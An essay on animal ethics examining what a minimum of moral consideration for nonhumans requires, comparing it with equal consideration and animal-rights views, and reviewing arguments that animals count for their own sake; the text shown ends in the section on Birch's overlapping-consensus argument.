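# Minimum moral consideration for nonhumans: how widely it is accepted and what it would require

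## What does it mean to give nonhumans some moral consideration?

Moral consideration means valuing something for its own sake when deciding what to do. Nearly everyone agrees that people deserve it. Philosophers disagree about what else does, and the candidates include chimpanzees, chickens, trees, ecosystems and AI systems. Many people who reject animal rights still accept that animals count for something. The idea of minimum consideration builds on this agreement. It means that nonhumans should count for their own sake, and by enough to change some real decisions. It does not require treating animals as the equals of humans or giving them rights.

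Suppose a shopper is choosing between a carton of a dozen eggs from caged hens and one from cage-free hens that costs a dollar more. Suppose also that the eggs are otherwise alike and that a hen suffers in the cage. A laying hen produces roughly 300 eggs a year, so a dozen eggs amounts to about two weeks of one hen's life.

If the hen's suffering counts for nothing, the shopper has no reason on her account to spend the extra dollar and buys the cheaper carton. The shopper makes the same choice if her suffering counts for one-trillionth as much as the same suffering in a human. If the shopper would pay $10,000 to spare a stranger two weeks of equally bad confinement, sparing the hen is worth a hundred-millionth of a dollar. At a high enough weight, the shopper pays the extra dollar. These figures are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them. A person who gives the hen's suffering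 a small enough weight will buy the same eggs as someone who gives it none, even though their moral views differ.

### For whose sake?

*Moral consideration of nonhumans in the ethics of artificial intelligence* (Owe and Baum, 2021) defines moral consideration of nonhumans as actively valuing them for their own sake, as opposed to ignoring them or valuing them only for what they do for humans. A shopper who buys more expensive, higher-welfare eggs only because they taste better, or because a friend is watching, helps hens but gives them no moral consideration, since their suffering played no part in the choice. Because the definition requires active valuing, a person can fail to meet it through neglect alone. Owe (2021), in a summary of the paper under the same title, distinguishes denying that nonhumans have value of their own from simply neglecting to recognise it, as a shopper who has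 never thought about hens does.

Philosophers call value of this kind intrinsic. *Nonhuman Value* (Owe, Baum and Coeckelbergh, 2022) contrasts it with extrinsic value, which a thing has for some other reason. One sort of extrinsic value is instrumental value, which a thing has because it helps to bring about something else of value. A hen has instrumental value to a farmer because she lays eggs, and a farmer who values her only for her eggs will see an injury to her as lost output. Ethical anthropocentrism, as Owe and colleagues use the term, is the view that only humans are intrinsically valuable. An anthropocentrist can oppose cages, say because disease in crowded sheds might spread to people, but cannot treat the hen's misery as a reason in its own right.

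Much the same line separates direct duties from indirect ones. A direct duty to treat a being well is owed to that being, while an indirect duty to do so is owed to someone else. The usual example comes from the eighteenth-century philosopher Immanuel Kant, who held that animals lack moral status but still argued against cruelty to them because it might breed habits that lead people to mistreat other humans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* explains that such reasons may be perfectly good, but they are not for the animal's sake.

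The case of a stray dog shows the difference between Kant's reason for not harming animals and a direct duty to them. Kicking a dog that nobody owns or loves still seems wrong, and Spelman uses this case in *Theories of Moral Considerability* to show what an appeal to the dog's own pain can explain. If the person kicking the dog were certain never to turn on a human, Kant's reason would weaken or disappear, while a direct duty to the dog would remain just as strong.

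Some cases are hard to sort this way. Many virtue ethicists object to harming animals because a person of good character would not do it. Some contractualists, who base morality on terms people could reasonably agree to, argue that nobody has to accept an agreement that leaves out beings they care about. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics and proponents disagree about whether such arguments give us reasons to consider those beings for their own sake. Public policy can be similarly hard to classify. A legislature may ban cages to satisfy voters who care about hens for the hens' sake. Owe and colleagues think such a policy can reasonably be read as giving hens intrinsic value, because the voters do, or as giving intrinsic value only to the voters' satisfaction, with hens mattering as a means to it. On the second reading, the hens are protected only as long as voters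 care about them.

### Whether a being counts and how much it counts

A being has moral status if people can owe something to it directly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that a being has this status if and only if it matters morally for its own sake, even if only "to some degree". For utilitarians, who judge actions by their total effect on welfare, this means that the being's interests must be included in the total. Other philosophers think it also means that there are reasons to act for the being's sake that can conflict with the best overall result, and that anyone who ignores these reasons without justification wrongs the being. The encyclopedia's *The Moral Status of Animals* similarly describes a morally considerable being as one "who can be wronged". People can give a hen minimum consideration without choosing between these approaches, as long as its suffering counts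 as a reason in their decisions and sometimes changes them.

Sentience is the most familiar ground for moral status, but the two are distinct. In the International Policy Digest interview *Jeff Sebo on Ethics, Sentience, and the Future of Moral Consideration*, the philosopher Jeff Sebo describes sentience as the ability to consciously experience positive or negative states, such as pleasure and pain. Consciousness is broader. If a being saw colours and heard sounds but nothing ever felt good or bad to it, it would be conscious but not sentient.

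Not everyone thinks sentience is what matters. Spelman sets out five theories of which beings deserve consideration. Ratiocentrism ties it to rationality and anthropocentrism to being human. Sentientism extends it to everything that has conscious experiences, biocentrism to all living organisms, and ecocentrism to the groups that help ecosystems flourish, such as wolf packs and aspen groves. Where a theory draws the boundary does not determine how much anything inside it counts.

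In *On Being Morally Considerable* (1978), the American philosopher Kenneth Goodpaster drew a central distinction between "moral considerability", which is whether a being deserves any consideration, and "moral significance", which is how much it deserves relative to others. He treated whether a tree deserves consideration as a separate question from whether trees deserve more of it than dogs, or dogs more than people. He also distinguished considerability from having rights.

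Goodpaster especially needed the distinction because he was defending the view that every living thing deserves consideration. If the two questions are confused, this view sounds absurd, as if it put a dandelion on a par with a child. Spelman mentions the standard complaint that biocentrism makes it wrong to weed a flower bed. Biocentrists can use Goodpaster's distinction to reply that plants may deserve consideration without deserving the same kind or amount of it as humans. Goodpaster also allowed that people might accept consideration for all life in principle but be able to act on it for far fewer beings, if only because they have to eat.

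The terminology is still unsettled. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral status calls "moral considerability" "extremely ambiguous", since some philosophers use it for a status that comes in degrees. According to the current entry, philosophers who accept degrees of moral status have not developed fine-grained views of what each degree involves, and have concentrated on the difference between beings with some status, such as dogs and rabbits, and beings with the highest. That leaves very little guidance on how much a dog or a rabbit should count in practice.

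Moral weight is how much a nonhuman's interest counts compared with a human interest of the same kind. It is easy to confuse with the size of the interest. The philosophers Peter Singer and Jeff McMahan both hold, on different grounds, that death is far worse for an ordinary adult human than for most animals. Someone who agrees has a much stronger reason to rescue a person than a rabbit because the rabbit has less to lose, even if they don't discount the rabbit's interests because of its species. The egg example avoids this complication by stipulating that the hen's suffering and the stranger's are equally bad.

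### What Owe and Baum ask for

Owe and Baum found in their survey that AI ethics mostly ignored nonhumans, and they want the field to give them "more consistent and extensive moral consideration". The same form of claim could apply to other fields. They do not specify which nonhumans to consider, how much consideration to give them, or how to balance the interests and values of humans against those of nonhumans. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the think tank behind the paper, says that how much consideration nonhumans should get relative to humans is an important question, but that the paper sets it aside in favour of "a more basic improvement". Owe adds that the claim requires no particular moral theory, so consequentialists, believers in strict duties and virtue ethicists could all accept it.

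This modesty may stem partly from how Owe and Baum diagnose the problem. In *Artificial Intelligence Needs Environmental Ethics* (2023), they describe AI ethics' focus on humans as mainly an oversight, and report that others in the field have generally welcomed their contributions. If people have forgotten nonhumans rather than rejected them, a reminder that demands little else might do a lot of good.

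But when nonhumans start with almost no consideration, even a tiny increase counts as "more". The survey has a related limit, since it recorded whether works on AI ethics pay attention to nonhumans. In *From AI for People to AI for the World and the Universe*, Baum and Owe (2023) call the attention they found "better than nothing" but "not enough". That is a judgement about how often nonhumans come up. A set of ethical principles can mention animals prominently and still allow them to be given a trillionth of the weight of humans.

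One of the paper's suggestions is some evidence that Owe and Baum have a larger weight in mind. As Owe summarises it, AI groups should acknowledge that a system could harm nonhumans so much that it would be better not to use it. A developer who gave animals a weight of a trillionth would rarely reach that conclusion. So the suggestion seems to assume a weight that can sometimes reverse a decision, though Owe and Baum don't specify its size.

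Leaving open *which* nonhumans count also has a drawback. Settlers introduced European rabbits to Australia in 1859, and the rabbits threatened the local ecosystem. Ecocentrism, as Spelman describes it, implies that the rabbits deserved no consideration and that Australians would have been justified in exterminating them. A sentientist has to count the suffering of every rabbit. An ecocentrist and a sentientist can both endorse more consideration for nonhumans and still disagree completely about whether to poison the rabbits.

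Baum and Owe insist only that some nonhumans matter for their own sake. They regard specific positions on animals, ecosystems or AI as open to scientific and moral debate. Sebo goes further, and his version has the advantage of specifying whom it covers. In Next Big Idea Club's *Does AI Deserve Our Protection?*, he asks for "at least minimal moral consideration" for all vertebrates, many invertebrates and many near-future AI systems, out of caution and humility.

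### Why "more than zero" is too weak

The claim that nonhumans matter "to some degree" requires very little, since a weight of one in a trillion satisfies it. An egg producer could sincerely declare that hens matter for their own sake and still keep every cage. A principle cannot help anyone choose if no realistic choice would violate it.

Any weight above zero would break an exact tie, but exact ties are rare. If the two cartons cost the same, a weight of a trillionth is enough to favour the uncaged hen. But the shopper values the hen's two weeks at only a hundred-millionth of a dollar, so having to reach for a higher shelf would reverse the choice.

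A better defence of the bare nonzero claim is that it changes what people have to argue about. Someone who gives hens no weight can dismiss evidence about their suffering as morally irrelevant, but someone who gives them even a trillionth has to treat it as relevant and explain why the number is so small. That seems a real gain, and it is why the step from zero to something deserves its own argument, even though it does not settle which eggs a shopper should buy.

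For that, the weight has to be effective as well as positive, meaning large enough that dropping it would change some real decisions. A smaller weight is negligible. How large an effective weight must be varies between decisions, depending on factors such as the stakes for the animal and the burden on the human. The animal's interests don't always have to prevail. A shopper short of money may think seriously about the hen and still buy the cheaper eggs. The test is whether leaving animals out would have changed any of the choices made by a person, company or government. People who dislike putting numbers on moral reasons can apply the same test by asking whether a duty to an animal ever overrides a human convenience.

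The minimum is still easy to meet. Someone who would pay one cent more for the uncaged hen's eggs, and actually faces that choice, meets it. Minimum consideration therefore rules out some conduct but leaves the larger disputes in animal ethics open. Spelman points out, for example, that even if animals deserve consideration, we can't conclude that eating them is wrong until we know whether they have rights, or how to weigh their interests against others.

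Animals are the main case for examining the claim because the arguments and evidence about them are the most developed. Philosophers have worked on animal ethics as a distinct subject for about fifty years, and an animal's interests are often not hard to identify. Owe and colleagues suggest that it may be straightforward to infer that a chicken does not enjoy confinement in a cramped factory-farm cage. Other cases are less clear. As Spelman notes, the sentience of insects is controversial, and many people think that bivalves such as mussels have none. On most views an ecosystem has no experiences at all, so an account of what is good for it cannot be based on pleasure and pain. Baum and Owe wrote in 2023 that sentient AI systems "might or might not yet be possible". There is much less doubt that a caged hen is badly off, so the disagreement about her is mostly over how much that should count.

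## How does a minimum differ from equal consideration and from rights?

Philosophers who agree that a caged hen is badly off can disagree about how much her suffering counts and whether a large enough benefit to humans could justify it. Their views range from Kant's, on which nobody owes the hen anything directly, to the view that people should stop using animals altogether. All of these views except Kant's require at least minimum consideration, but someone can accept the minimum without accepting a stronger view.

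### What people owe animals, from least to most

Kant based moral status on reason. In his view, a being that can think of itself as "I" is a person, and animals are things that people may use at their discretion. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, a man who shoots his dog because it can no longer work fails in no duty to the dog, although he damages his own humanity. Kant called such indirect duties duties "with regard to" animals (Denis 2011, *Duties regarding animals*). He allowed people to kill animals quickly and without pain, but condemned agonising experiments done for mere speculation when researchers could reach the same result without them. On this view, an animal's interest has no force of its own, so nothing has to override it.

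The philosopher Shelly Kagan argues in *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics* that animals count, but for less than people. The essay summarizes his book *How to Count Animals, more or less* (2019). He reasons that the features that make a being count come in degrees, so beings with more of them should count for more unless something special prevents it. Brouwer and van der Deijl report in *All Animals are Equal, but Some More than Others?* (2020) that the feature Kagan relies on is agency, which he defines broadly as having preferences and acting on them. They object that a thermostat might pass this test, since Kagan does not require the preferences to involve any feeling.

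On Kagan's view, a mouse's pain matters less than an equally bad human pain, so people may accept more pain in mice to prevent less pain in humans. He also considers giving animals weaker rights against harm than humans have, so that a smaller benefit would override them. He does not specify how much less animal pain matters or how strong the rights would be, and describes the theory as a sketch.

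Robert Nozick discussed a different combination in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), under the slogan "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people". It requires maximising the total happiness of all living beings, within strict limits on what anyone may do to a human. People may therefore sacrifice an animal whenever doing so raises total happiness, but may not sacrifice a person for that reason. Nozick did not adopt the position, and doubted that utilitarianism alone was enough even for animals.

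Equal consideration does not allow an animal's interests to be discounted relative to similar human interests. Peter Singer, whose *Animal Liberation* (1975) made the principle famous, held that "pains of the same intensity and duration are equally bad", whether humans or animals feel them. Sentience is enough for a being's interests to count, and only a greater interest, or a greater sum of interests, can override them. As a utilitarian, Singer applied the same rule to humans.

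*Moral Status*, by David DeGrazia and Joseph Millum, accepts equal consideration for all sentient beings but adds rights for some of them. Its first approximation closely resembles Nozick's slogan, but drops the demand that people always maximise happiness. On this view, rights belong to beings who understand their lives as a sort of story, because they have long-term plans that need protection. DeGrazia and Millum imagine a former rower, newly a father, whose country conscripts him to train for the Olympics far from home. He has a right to refuse even if the country would gain more than he would lose.

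A being that lives from moment to moment has no such plans to lose. Many animals fall in between. A dog that hides a bone to dig up later has some sense of its own future, so DeGrazia and Millum give it a right too, though a smaller benefit can override that right.

Alasdair Cochrane extends rights to sentient animals in *Animal Rights Without Liberation* (2012), but denies that most of them have a right to freedom. In his theory, a being has a right when one of its interests is strong enough to put others under a duty. Animals' interests in avoiding suffering and in staying alive are generally strong enough. Most animals cannot form and revise their own plans of life, so their interest in liberty is strong enough only when confinement makes them suffer. People may therefore keep and even own animals, as long as they don't hurt or kill them. Whether a duty exists also depends on competing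 interests, so these rights are not absolute.

In *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983), Tom Regan argued that every "subject-of-a-life" has rights. A subject-of-a-life has beliefs, preferences, memories and expectations, and its life matters to it regardless of what others think. Regan argued that normal mammals aged one year or older clearly qualify. He held that all subjects-of-a-life have equal inherent value, and that nobody may harm one merely because the benefits to others would outweigh the harm.

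Gary Francione extends rights further than Regan does, to all sentient beings. In *Introduction to Animal Rights* (2000), he argues that these beings have a right not to be property, so people should abolish the use of animals as resources, however kind the treatment. He allows that someone may rescue a child rather than a dog from a burning house. But he thinks most supposed conflicts between humans and animals arise only because people breed animals to use them.

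These views can't be neatly ranked from weakest to strongest. Regan's protections are stronger than Singer's, but his argument clearly covers fewer animals, since a fish might feel pain without being a subject-of-a-life. Nozick's hybrid can count a mouse's happiness in full, while graded status counts it for less. Yet a hierarchical theory of the kind Kagan explores might give the mouse a right that Nozick's hybrid denies it.

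### Three cases

The table shows what each view implies about three cases. In the first, an experiment will cause pain to fifty mice and yield a cure for a serious human disease, and no other method would work. In the second, a farmer who has given a pig a good life kills it painlessly to feed people who have plenty of other food. In the third, a farmer castrates piglets and could give them an effective painkiller for a few cents each. Not every philosopher discusses every case, so some entries are inferences from their principles.

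| View | Painful experiment that yields a cure | Painless killing for food | Cheap painkiller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect duties only | Allowed | Allowed | Right, but for the sake of human character |
| Graded status | Allowed if the cure outweighs the mice's discounted pain and any rights they have | Depends on the discount and on the strength of the pig's rights | Required |
| Utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people | Allowed if it raises total happiness | Allowed if total happiness does not fall, for instance because another happy pig replaces this one | Required |
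| Equal consideration (utilitarian) | Allowed if the cure outweighs the mice's pain, counted in full | Depends on what the pig loses and whether another happy pig replaces it | Required |
| Equal consideration, with rights for self-aware beings | Allowed on the same terms for mice; forbidden for great apes | Hard to justify if the pig has a sense of its own future; otherwise depends on the harms and benefits | Required |
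| Interest-based rights | Forbidden | Forbidden | Required |
| Rights of subjects-of-a-life | Forbidden | Forbidden | Required, but farming pigs for food must also end |
| Abolition of animal use | Forbidden | Forbidden, as is raising the pig to eat | Not enough, because the farm should not exist |
| Minimum consideration | Open | Open | Required at some price, though perhaps not this one |

The minimum comes closest to the stronger views in the case of the painkiller. Anyone who gives the piglets' pain substantial weight will think the painkiller is worth a few cents. But someone who would pay at most a tenth of a cent also meets the minimum, and would refuse to buy the painkiller.

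The minimum doesn't settle whether the experiment is justified, but it does require people to count the mice's pain against it when they decide. If researchers could find the same cure without hurting the mice, a person who gave the pain an effective weight would have to prefer the painless method at some extra expense, even if only a very small one.

Equal consideration requires much more than this. DeGrazia and Millum note that defenders of animal research often claim utilitarian support, but reply that a real experiment offers only a chance of a benefit, while the harm to the animals is usually certain. Researchers also have to count the harm from cramped housing and isolation, and to show that the experiment is better than every reasonable alternative, including cell cultures, computer models, studies with human volunteers and doing nothing. The evidence that rodents are good models for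 human disease is also not very strong. DeGrazia and Millum conclude that a great deal of rodent research is unjustified, though testing a vaccine for a deadly infection might be justified. The experiment in my example is unusually easy to defend because the cure is certain and there is no alternative.

Even people who give animals equal consideration disagree about killing them. In *Consequentialism and Nonhuman Animals*, John and Sebo (2020) discuss the "logic of the larder", the argument that if a farmed animal has a life worth living and exists only because people will eat it, buying its meat seems to add to the happiness in the world. Minimum consideration cannot settle whether this is right, because someone who gives real weight to a pig's pain can think that a painless death does it no harm, or that death is the worst thing that could happen to it.

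The argument about the contented pig has little bearing on most farms, or on most purchases of eggs or chicken in ordinary shops. John and Sebo report that chickens make up over 99 percent of the land animals farmed in the United States, and that about 98 percent of those farmed for eggs live in large industrial operations. They think these chickens' lives are clearly bad for them.

### Outbidding a weight and reaching a limit

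If an animal's interests are weighed against the interests of others, a large enough benefit to others can always outweigh them. A right limits when people may act on that comparison. Suppose each of the fifty mice suffers one unit of harm and the cure brings humans 60 units of benefit. If the mice's interests count as much as humans', the experiment can go ahead because 60 exceeds 50. If they count a tenth as much, the mice's harm shrinks to 5 units, and a cure that brought only 6 units of benefit would be enough. If the mice have a right not to suffer for the benefit of others, the experiment is wrong whether the benefit is 6 units or 60.

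Many philosophers think rights have thresholds, so that it may be wrong to kill one innocent person to save five but not to save a million. A right with a threshold differs from giving an interest very heavy weight, though the two can look alike.

Suppose that hurting one mouse would spare two other mice the same pain. If mice have moral weight but no rights, hurting the one is better because it causes less pain in total. Raising the weight of mice from the minimum to full equality doesn't change this, because the weight of the other two rises by the same factor. A right not to be hurt can protect the one mouse, at least until far more than two others are at stake.

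Animals can have rights without being treated the same as humans in every emergency. Regan imagined four people and a dog in a lifeboat that will sink unless one of them goes overboard. He would sacrifice the dog because death would harm it less than it would harm any of the people, and he said he would make the same choice if a million dogs were at stake. He compared the harm to one individual with the harm to another and refused to add harms together, so his argument does not depend on the benefits to humans outweighing the harm to the dogs. He also did not think the lifeboat case justified experiments on dogs, because a researcher forces the animal into a danger it did not already face.

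So a rights theorist and someone who gives animals' interests only a weight can agree about the lifeboat but disagree about the laboratory. They may also differ less in practice than in theory. John and Sebo believe that the best action is the one that produces the most pleasure, net of pain, for all sentient beings. But they advise most people, in most situations, to respect rights when deciding what to do, because people who calculate case by case lack information and are prone to bias. The risk of bias seems particularly relevant when the person adding up the benefits of an experiment or a meal will also receive them. On their account, someone can believe that only weights ultimately matter and still treat an animal's life as more or less off limits.

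Under minimum consideration, an animal's protection depends on what people stand to gain, and it can vanish if they would have to give up more to spare the animal.

### Equal consideration without equal treatment

Equal consideration applies to equal interests, and the interests of humans and animals are often unequal. DeGrazia and Millum compare a healthy adult with a healthy cat. Death usually deprives the human of more, including relationships and unfinished projects. Confinement to a single house harms both, but it usually deprives the human of more that matters. Unlike cats, children also need schooling. Someone who saves the human first, keeps the cat indoors for its safety and sends only the child to school may be giving all of them equal consideration.

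Graded status, unlike equal consideration, gives less weight to the interests of a being with lower moral status, even after accounting for everything that being stands to lose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person would lose 100 units of well-being by dying and a cat would lose 5. A believer in equal consideration saves the person because the person would lose more, and needs no theory of human superiority to do so. Now suppose that the person and the cat have equally painful toothaches and there is only one dose of painkiller. If nothing else is at stake, equal consideration gives no reason to prefer the person, but graded status does.

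This explains why equal consideration often seems less radical than its name suggests. DeGrazia and Millum use it to defend killing disease-carrying rodents that have invaded a family's house, when gentler methods have failed. They see this as an advantage over a theory that gives full rights to every sentient being, which would seem to protect the rodents. They also think equal consideration lets people give all their charitable effort to humans, because no one can meet all the need in the world.

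Equal consideration can also be much more radical than common opinion. It implies that fifty mice in moderate pain count as much as fifty people in equally bad pain, and few laboratories or farms treat animals this way. Minimum consideration avoids this conclusion because it lets us give animal pain less weight than equal human pain. Someone can defend the minimum without thinking this discount is justified, as long as they think animals should make a difference to some decisions either way.

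### Are unequal weights arbitrary?

Egalitarians object that discounting the interests of nonhumans is a form of prejudice. Singer compared speciesism with racism. He argued that racists give greater weight to the interests of their own race when interests clash, and that speciesists do the same for their own species.

A defender of unequal weights can reply that people count for more because they reason, make plans or act morally, not because of their species. DeGrazia and Millum ask why any of this should affect how much a pain matters. In the toothache case, the person and the cat suffer equally, so the defender cannot answer that the person has more at stake. DeGrazia and Millum also point out that some humans lack whatever ability the defender chooses. Their example is Fred, a man whose severe cognitive disability means he will never have the capacities of a person in their sense. If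 a cat's pain counts for less because the cat cannot plan its life, it is hard to see why Fred's pain should count in full.

They add that a scale of moral status is hard to limit to differences between species. If people count for more than monkeys because their minds are more complex, and monkeys count for more than turtles for the same reason, then people with more complex minds should count for more than other people. A scale with only two levels, one for people and one for animals, would avoid this, but its defender would have to explain why differences in mental capacity matter so much at one point and nowhere else.

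Kagan thinks severely impaired humans probably do have a lower status than other people, though he raises it somewhat because they could have been persons. He thinks the differences in status between ordinary adults are too small to affect any decision. For those who still find such differences troubling, he suggests that moral rules should suit the people who have to follow them. People cannot reliably sort every creature by its mental capacities, so the best rules would probably recognise about half a dozen levels, with all ordinary adults in the same one.

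As an illustration, Kagan puts great apes and dolphins just below persons, followed by dogs, pigs and parrots, and then rabbits and cows. He puts most birds, presumably including the caged hen, on the same level as fish and reptiles, above insects and spiders.

This gives a scale with few steps, but it makes the equal status of ordinary people depend partly on our inability to tell them apart well enough. The appeal to what impaired humans could have been is also weak. DeGrazia and Millum remark that a seed with the potential to become an apple tree does not already have leaves, and a being that merely could have had an ability seems even further from having it.

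Kagan's main positive argument concerns fairness. Many people think that benefits should go first to those who are worse off. As Brouwer and van der Deijl summarise the argument, animals typically have much less well-being than humans, so if the two had equal status, people would have to devote almost all their efforts to improving animals' lives. Kagan finds this unacceptable, and a lower status for animals avoids it. He also appeals to cases where a person and an animal both need help and have the same amount of well-being at stake, in which he is inclined to think it better to help the person.

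Egalitarians can reject the conclusion about fairness without discounting anyone's interests. Brouwer and van der Deijl argue that egalitarians can resist Kagan's charge of excessive demands. Nicolas Delon, a philosopher commenting in an online forum, sees the argument's appeal but replies that many other morally relevant facts might explain why people need not shift resources to mice on a massive scale. The freedom to choose among good causes could be one such fact. It would explain why people may help humans first, but not Kagan's further judgement that helping the human is better.

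DeGrazia and Millum give reasons to distrust that judgement. People benefit from believing that animals count for less, they have a long record of bias against those who seem different, and animals cannot argue back. Although the judgement could still be true, these points make it weak evidence, especially when so much of Kagan's case relies on judgements of this kind.

Delon also raises a dilemma about the properties that are supposed to raise a being's status. If a property affects how much a being can gain or lose, the size of its interests already reflects that property, and discounting those interests for lower status counts it twice. Suppose a mouse has a tenth as much to lose from death as a human because its capacity for well-being is more limited. Discounting the mouse's interests by another factor of ten for that same limited capacity turns a ratio of ten to one into a hundred to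 one. If the property has nothing to do with what can harm or benefit the being, Delon finds it hard to see why the property should determine how to treat that being.

I think the egalitarians have the stronger argument about pain. Kagan gives a reason to expect status to vary if the features behind it vary, but he doesn't explain why the ability to plan a career makes a toothache matter more. Much of what makes his view attractive, such as saving a person before a mouse, follows from the person's greater interests, without discounting the mouse's.

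Egalitarians still face part of this problem. DeGrazia and Millum make the strength of rights depend on self-awareness, which also comes in degrees. Their only argument for giving rights to people like Fred is a practical one, that the law works better if every living human has rights from birth. They admit that this argument would fail in a society that did not mind treating such people differently. Everyone's interests would still count equally there, which would protect Fred better than a status discount would, but he would lack the extra protection of a right.

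The dispute affects how far people should go beyond a minimum more than it affects the case for the minimum itself. Kagan calls the present treatment of animals "a moral horror of unspeakable proportions", and worries that readers will mistake his hierarchy for an excuse. Giving an animal's interests less weight weakens the reason to help it but does not remove that reason. If a piglet's pain counts for a tenth as much as a person's, and sparing a person that pain would be worth ten dollars, then sparing the piglet is worth one dollar, still many times the price of the painkiller.

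## Why should nonhumans count for more than nothing?

Kagan, Singer and Regan disagree about how much a piglet's pain counts, but all three hold that it counts for the piglet's own sake. Kant denied this, and some more recent philosophers agree with him. People who think Kant was wrong usually rely on one of four arguments. Which one they use matters, because proving only that hens count for more than zero doesn't prove that it's wrong to buy the cheaper eggs.

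### What humans share with other animals

Jeremy Bentham, the English founder of modern utilitarianism, wrote in a book that appeared in 1789 that the question about animals is whether they can suffer, and that whether they can reason or talk is beside the point. In steps, the argument runs:

1. A person's pain matters for its own sake because of how it feels to that person.
2. Hens and many other animals also feel pain.
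3. A feature that makes something matter in one being makes it matter in every being that has the feature, unless some relevant difference gets in the way.
4. So a hen's pain matters for its own sake, unless there is such a difference.

Pain is the easiest case, but Owe and Baum argue more generally that what people value for its own sake in humans also occurs in other animals. Someone who values human friendship in this way, for example, needs a reason to give no value to the bond between two elephants.

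This argument supports giving animals' pain a weight well above zero. If pain matters because of how it feels, a pain that feels half as bad should matter about half as much, and the premises give no reason to count it at a trillionth. An opponent can still discount animals' pain, as Kagan does, but the discount would have to be enormous to make the hen irrelevant. The shopper who would pay $10,000 to spare a stranger two weeks of confinement could discount the hen's equally bad confinement by a factor of a thousand and still have reason to pay up to ten dollars to prevent it.

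An opponent can also ask why a harm should start to count once somebody feels it. Drought harms a tree, yet few people think this gives anyone a duty to water it. The philosopher Jonathan Birch (2024) offers an answer in *The Edge of Sentience*. He considers an animal whose whole experience is a kind of white noise, neither pleasant nor unpleasant, and doubts that this would justify putting its interests ahead of those of a similar animal that experienced nothing. Pain is different because an animal in pain feels that something is going badly for it. As far as anyone can tell, a tree in a drought experiences nothing.

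### No trait that all humans have and all animals lack

Bentham also remarked that a full-grown horse or dog is more rational than a month-old baby. Later philosophers built a separate argument on this kind of comparison, often called the argument from species overlap:

1. Every human deserves moral consideration for their own sake, including babies and people with severe cognitive disabilities.
2. Whatever trait someone picks to explain this, either some humans lack it or some animals have it.
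3. Membership of the human species does not explain it by itself.
4. So at least some animals deserve moral consideration for their own sake.

In *Moral Circle Explosion*, Sebo argues against the view that only rational beings count. He grants that a being may need language and reason to have duties, because it must be able to ask what it ought to do. But people have duties to a baby even though the baby has none. He also argues against using species membership to decide who counts. He calls a species an abstract category that people often define partly by shared genes, and he sees no reason why a particular set of genes should determine who matters.

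How much weight the argument gives nonhumans depends on what its first premise says. Someone who thinks it is worth paying a dentist to cure the toothache of a man like Fred, and who finds nothing in his mind that sets him apart from a dog, has to explain why curing the dog's toothache is worth almost nothing. One explanation is that he is somebody's son and a fellow citizen. Such relationships can justify doing more for him, but they don't reduce the dog's moral weight to zero, just as loving one's own children doesn't make other people's children worthless.

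Timothy Hsiao rejects the claim that no trait divides humans from animals. In *In Defense of Eating Meat* (2015), he bases moral status on a root capacity for rational agency, which he thinks every human has by nature, even if immaturity, injury or disability prevents its use. On his view, a baby who has not yet developed this capacity and a man in a coma who cannot exercise it both still have it, but a dog never did. The view is attractive because it covers every human and fits the common thought that being unable to reason is a misfortune for a man but not for a dog. It also avoids the objection that a potential for reason is no better than a seed's potential for leaves, because Hsiao holds that the root capacity is already present.

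Even if he is right about that, he has explained only why all humans count. To show that dogs count for nothing, he also needs the claim that no other feature is enough for a being to count, which the shared-attributes argument directly challenges. He also faces DeGrazia and Millum's question of why such a capacity should affect how much a toothache matters, especially in a man who will never be able to use it. Sebo adds that there is reason for suspicion because humans are judging the value of traits that humans happen to have.

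### Morality as an agreement among rational people

In *The Animals Issue* (1992), Peter Carruthers defended another way to count all humans and no animals, a form of contractualism on which moral rules are the ones that rational agents would agree to live by. Animals cannot take part in such an agreement, and the agents who do have no need to bargain on a hen's behalf. The agents would protect hens if they had to choose the rules without knowing whether they would turn out to be people or hens. But Carruthers argued that this procedure assumes hens have moral standing and so cannot prove that they do.

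Babies cannot bargain either, but Carruthers thought rational agents would still give every human full protection. A rule that sorted humans by mental ability would invite abuse, because the line would be hard to draw and people could easily move it. People also love their children and ageing parents, and a society whose rules left them out would not be stable. He saw no comparable danger in a line between humans and animals, because everybody can recognise it. If he is right, the overlap argument fails, since the reasons for protecting a baby don't apply to a dog with a similar mind.

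Birch reports that Carruthers still objected to cruelty, because it expresses a bad character and offends animal lovers, who have a right to have others take their concerns seriously. But Carruthers thought that concern for animals diverts help from humans, and called it "an irrelevance to be opposed rather than encouraged". Birch doubts that Carruthers still holds this view, but knows of no later publication that directly replaces it.

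Birch tests such views with a chief executive who orders his farmers by email to pack their chickens more tightly. The executive can satisfy Carruthers by listening politely to animal advocates and then sending the same email. Kant's view is a little harder to satisfy because it holds that cruelty violates a duty to oneself to cultivate empathy, which makes cruelty wrong even if the cruel person never goes on to hurt a human. Birch thinks this answers critics who say that Kant would permit cruelty by anyone who can mentally separate animals from people. But an email sent from a distant office may not dull anyone's empathy, and a person born without empathy has none to lose. The executive may therefore have done nothing wrong on Kant's account, however badly the chickens fare.

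A contractualist who treats the contract as only one part of morality can accept that the executive wrongs the chickens. John Rawls, whose theory of justice is the best-known modern contract theory, acknowledged that people owe animals a duty of compassion. On this approach, chickens have no place in the agreement about how to share rights and resources, but their suffering still counts. Carruthers could reject this compromise. His position is consistent, and little in these replies would compel someone unmoved by the case of the crowded chickens to change their mind.

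### Agreement about gratuitous suffering

Birch tries to avoid having to win that argument. In an interview, Overthink Podcast's *The Edge of Sentience*, he borrows Rawls's idea of an overlapping consensus, a principle that people with different moral outlooks can all accept for their own reasons. His argument has roughly this structure:

1. Every reasonable moral theory, and every major religion, gives people a reason not to cause gratuitous suffering to sentient beings.
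2. If competing views all support a duty, a society can act on it without deciding which view is correct.
3. Many animals are sentient, or there is a realistic possibility that they are.
4. So people ought, at minimum, to avoid causing these animals gratuitous suffering.

Utilitarians accept a duty to give nonhumans some moral consideration because suffering is bad, and Kantians accept it because cruelty damages the person who commits it. Jews, Christians and Muslims can derive this duty from human stewardship of other creatures, and followers of Indian religions can derive it from *ahimsa*, the principle of non-violence.

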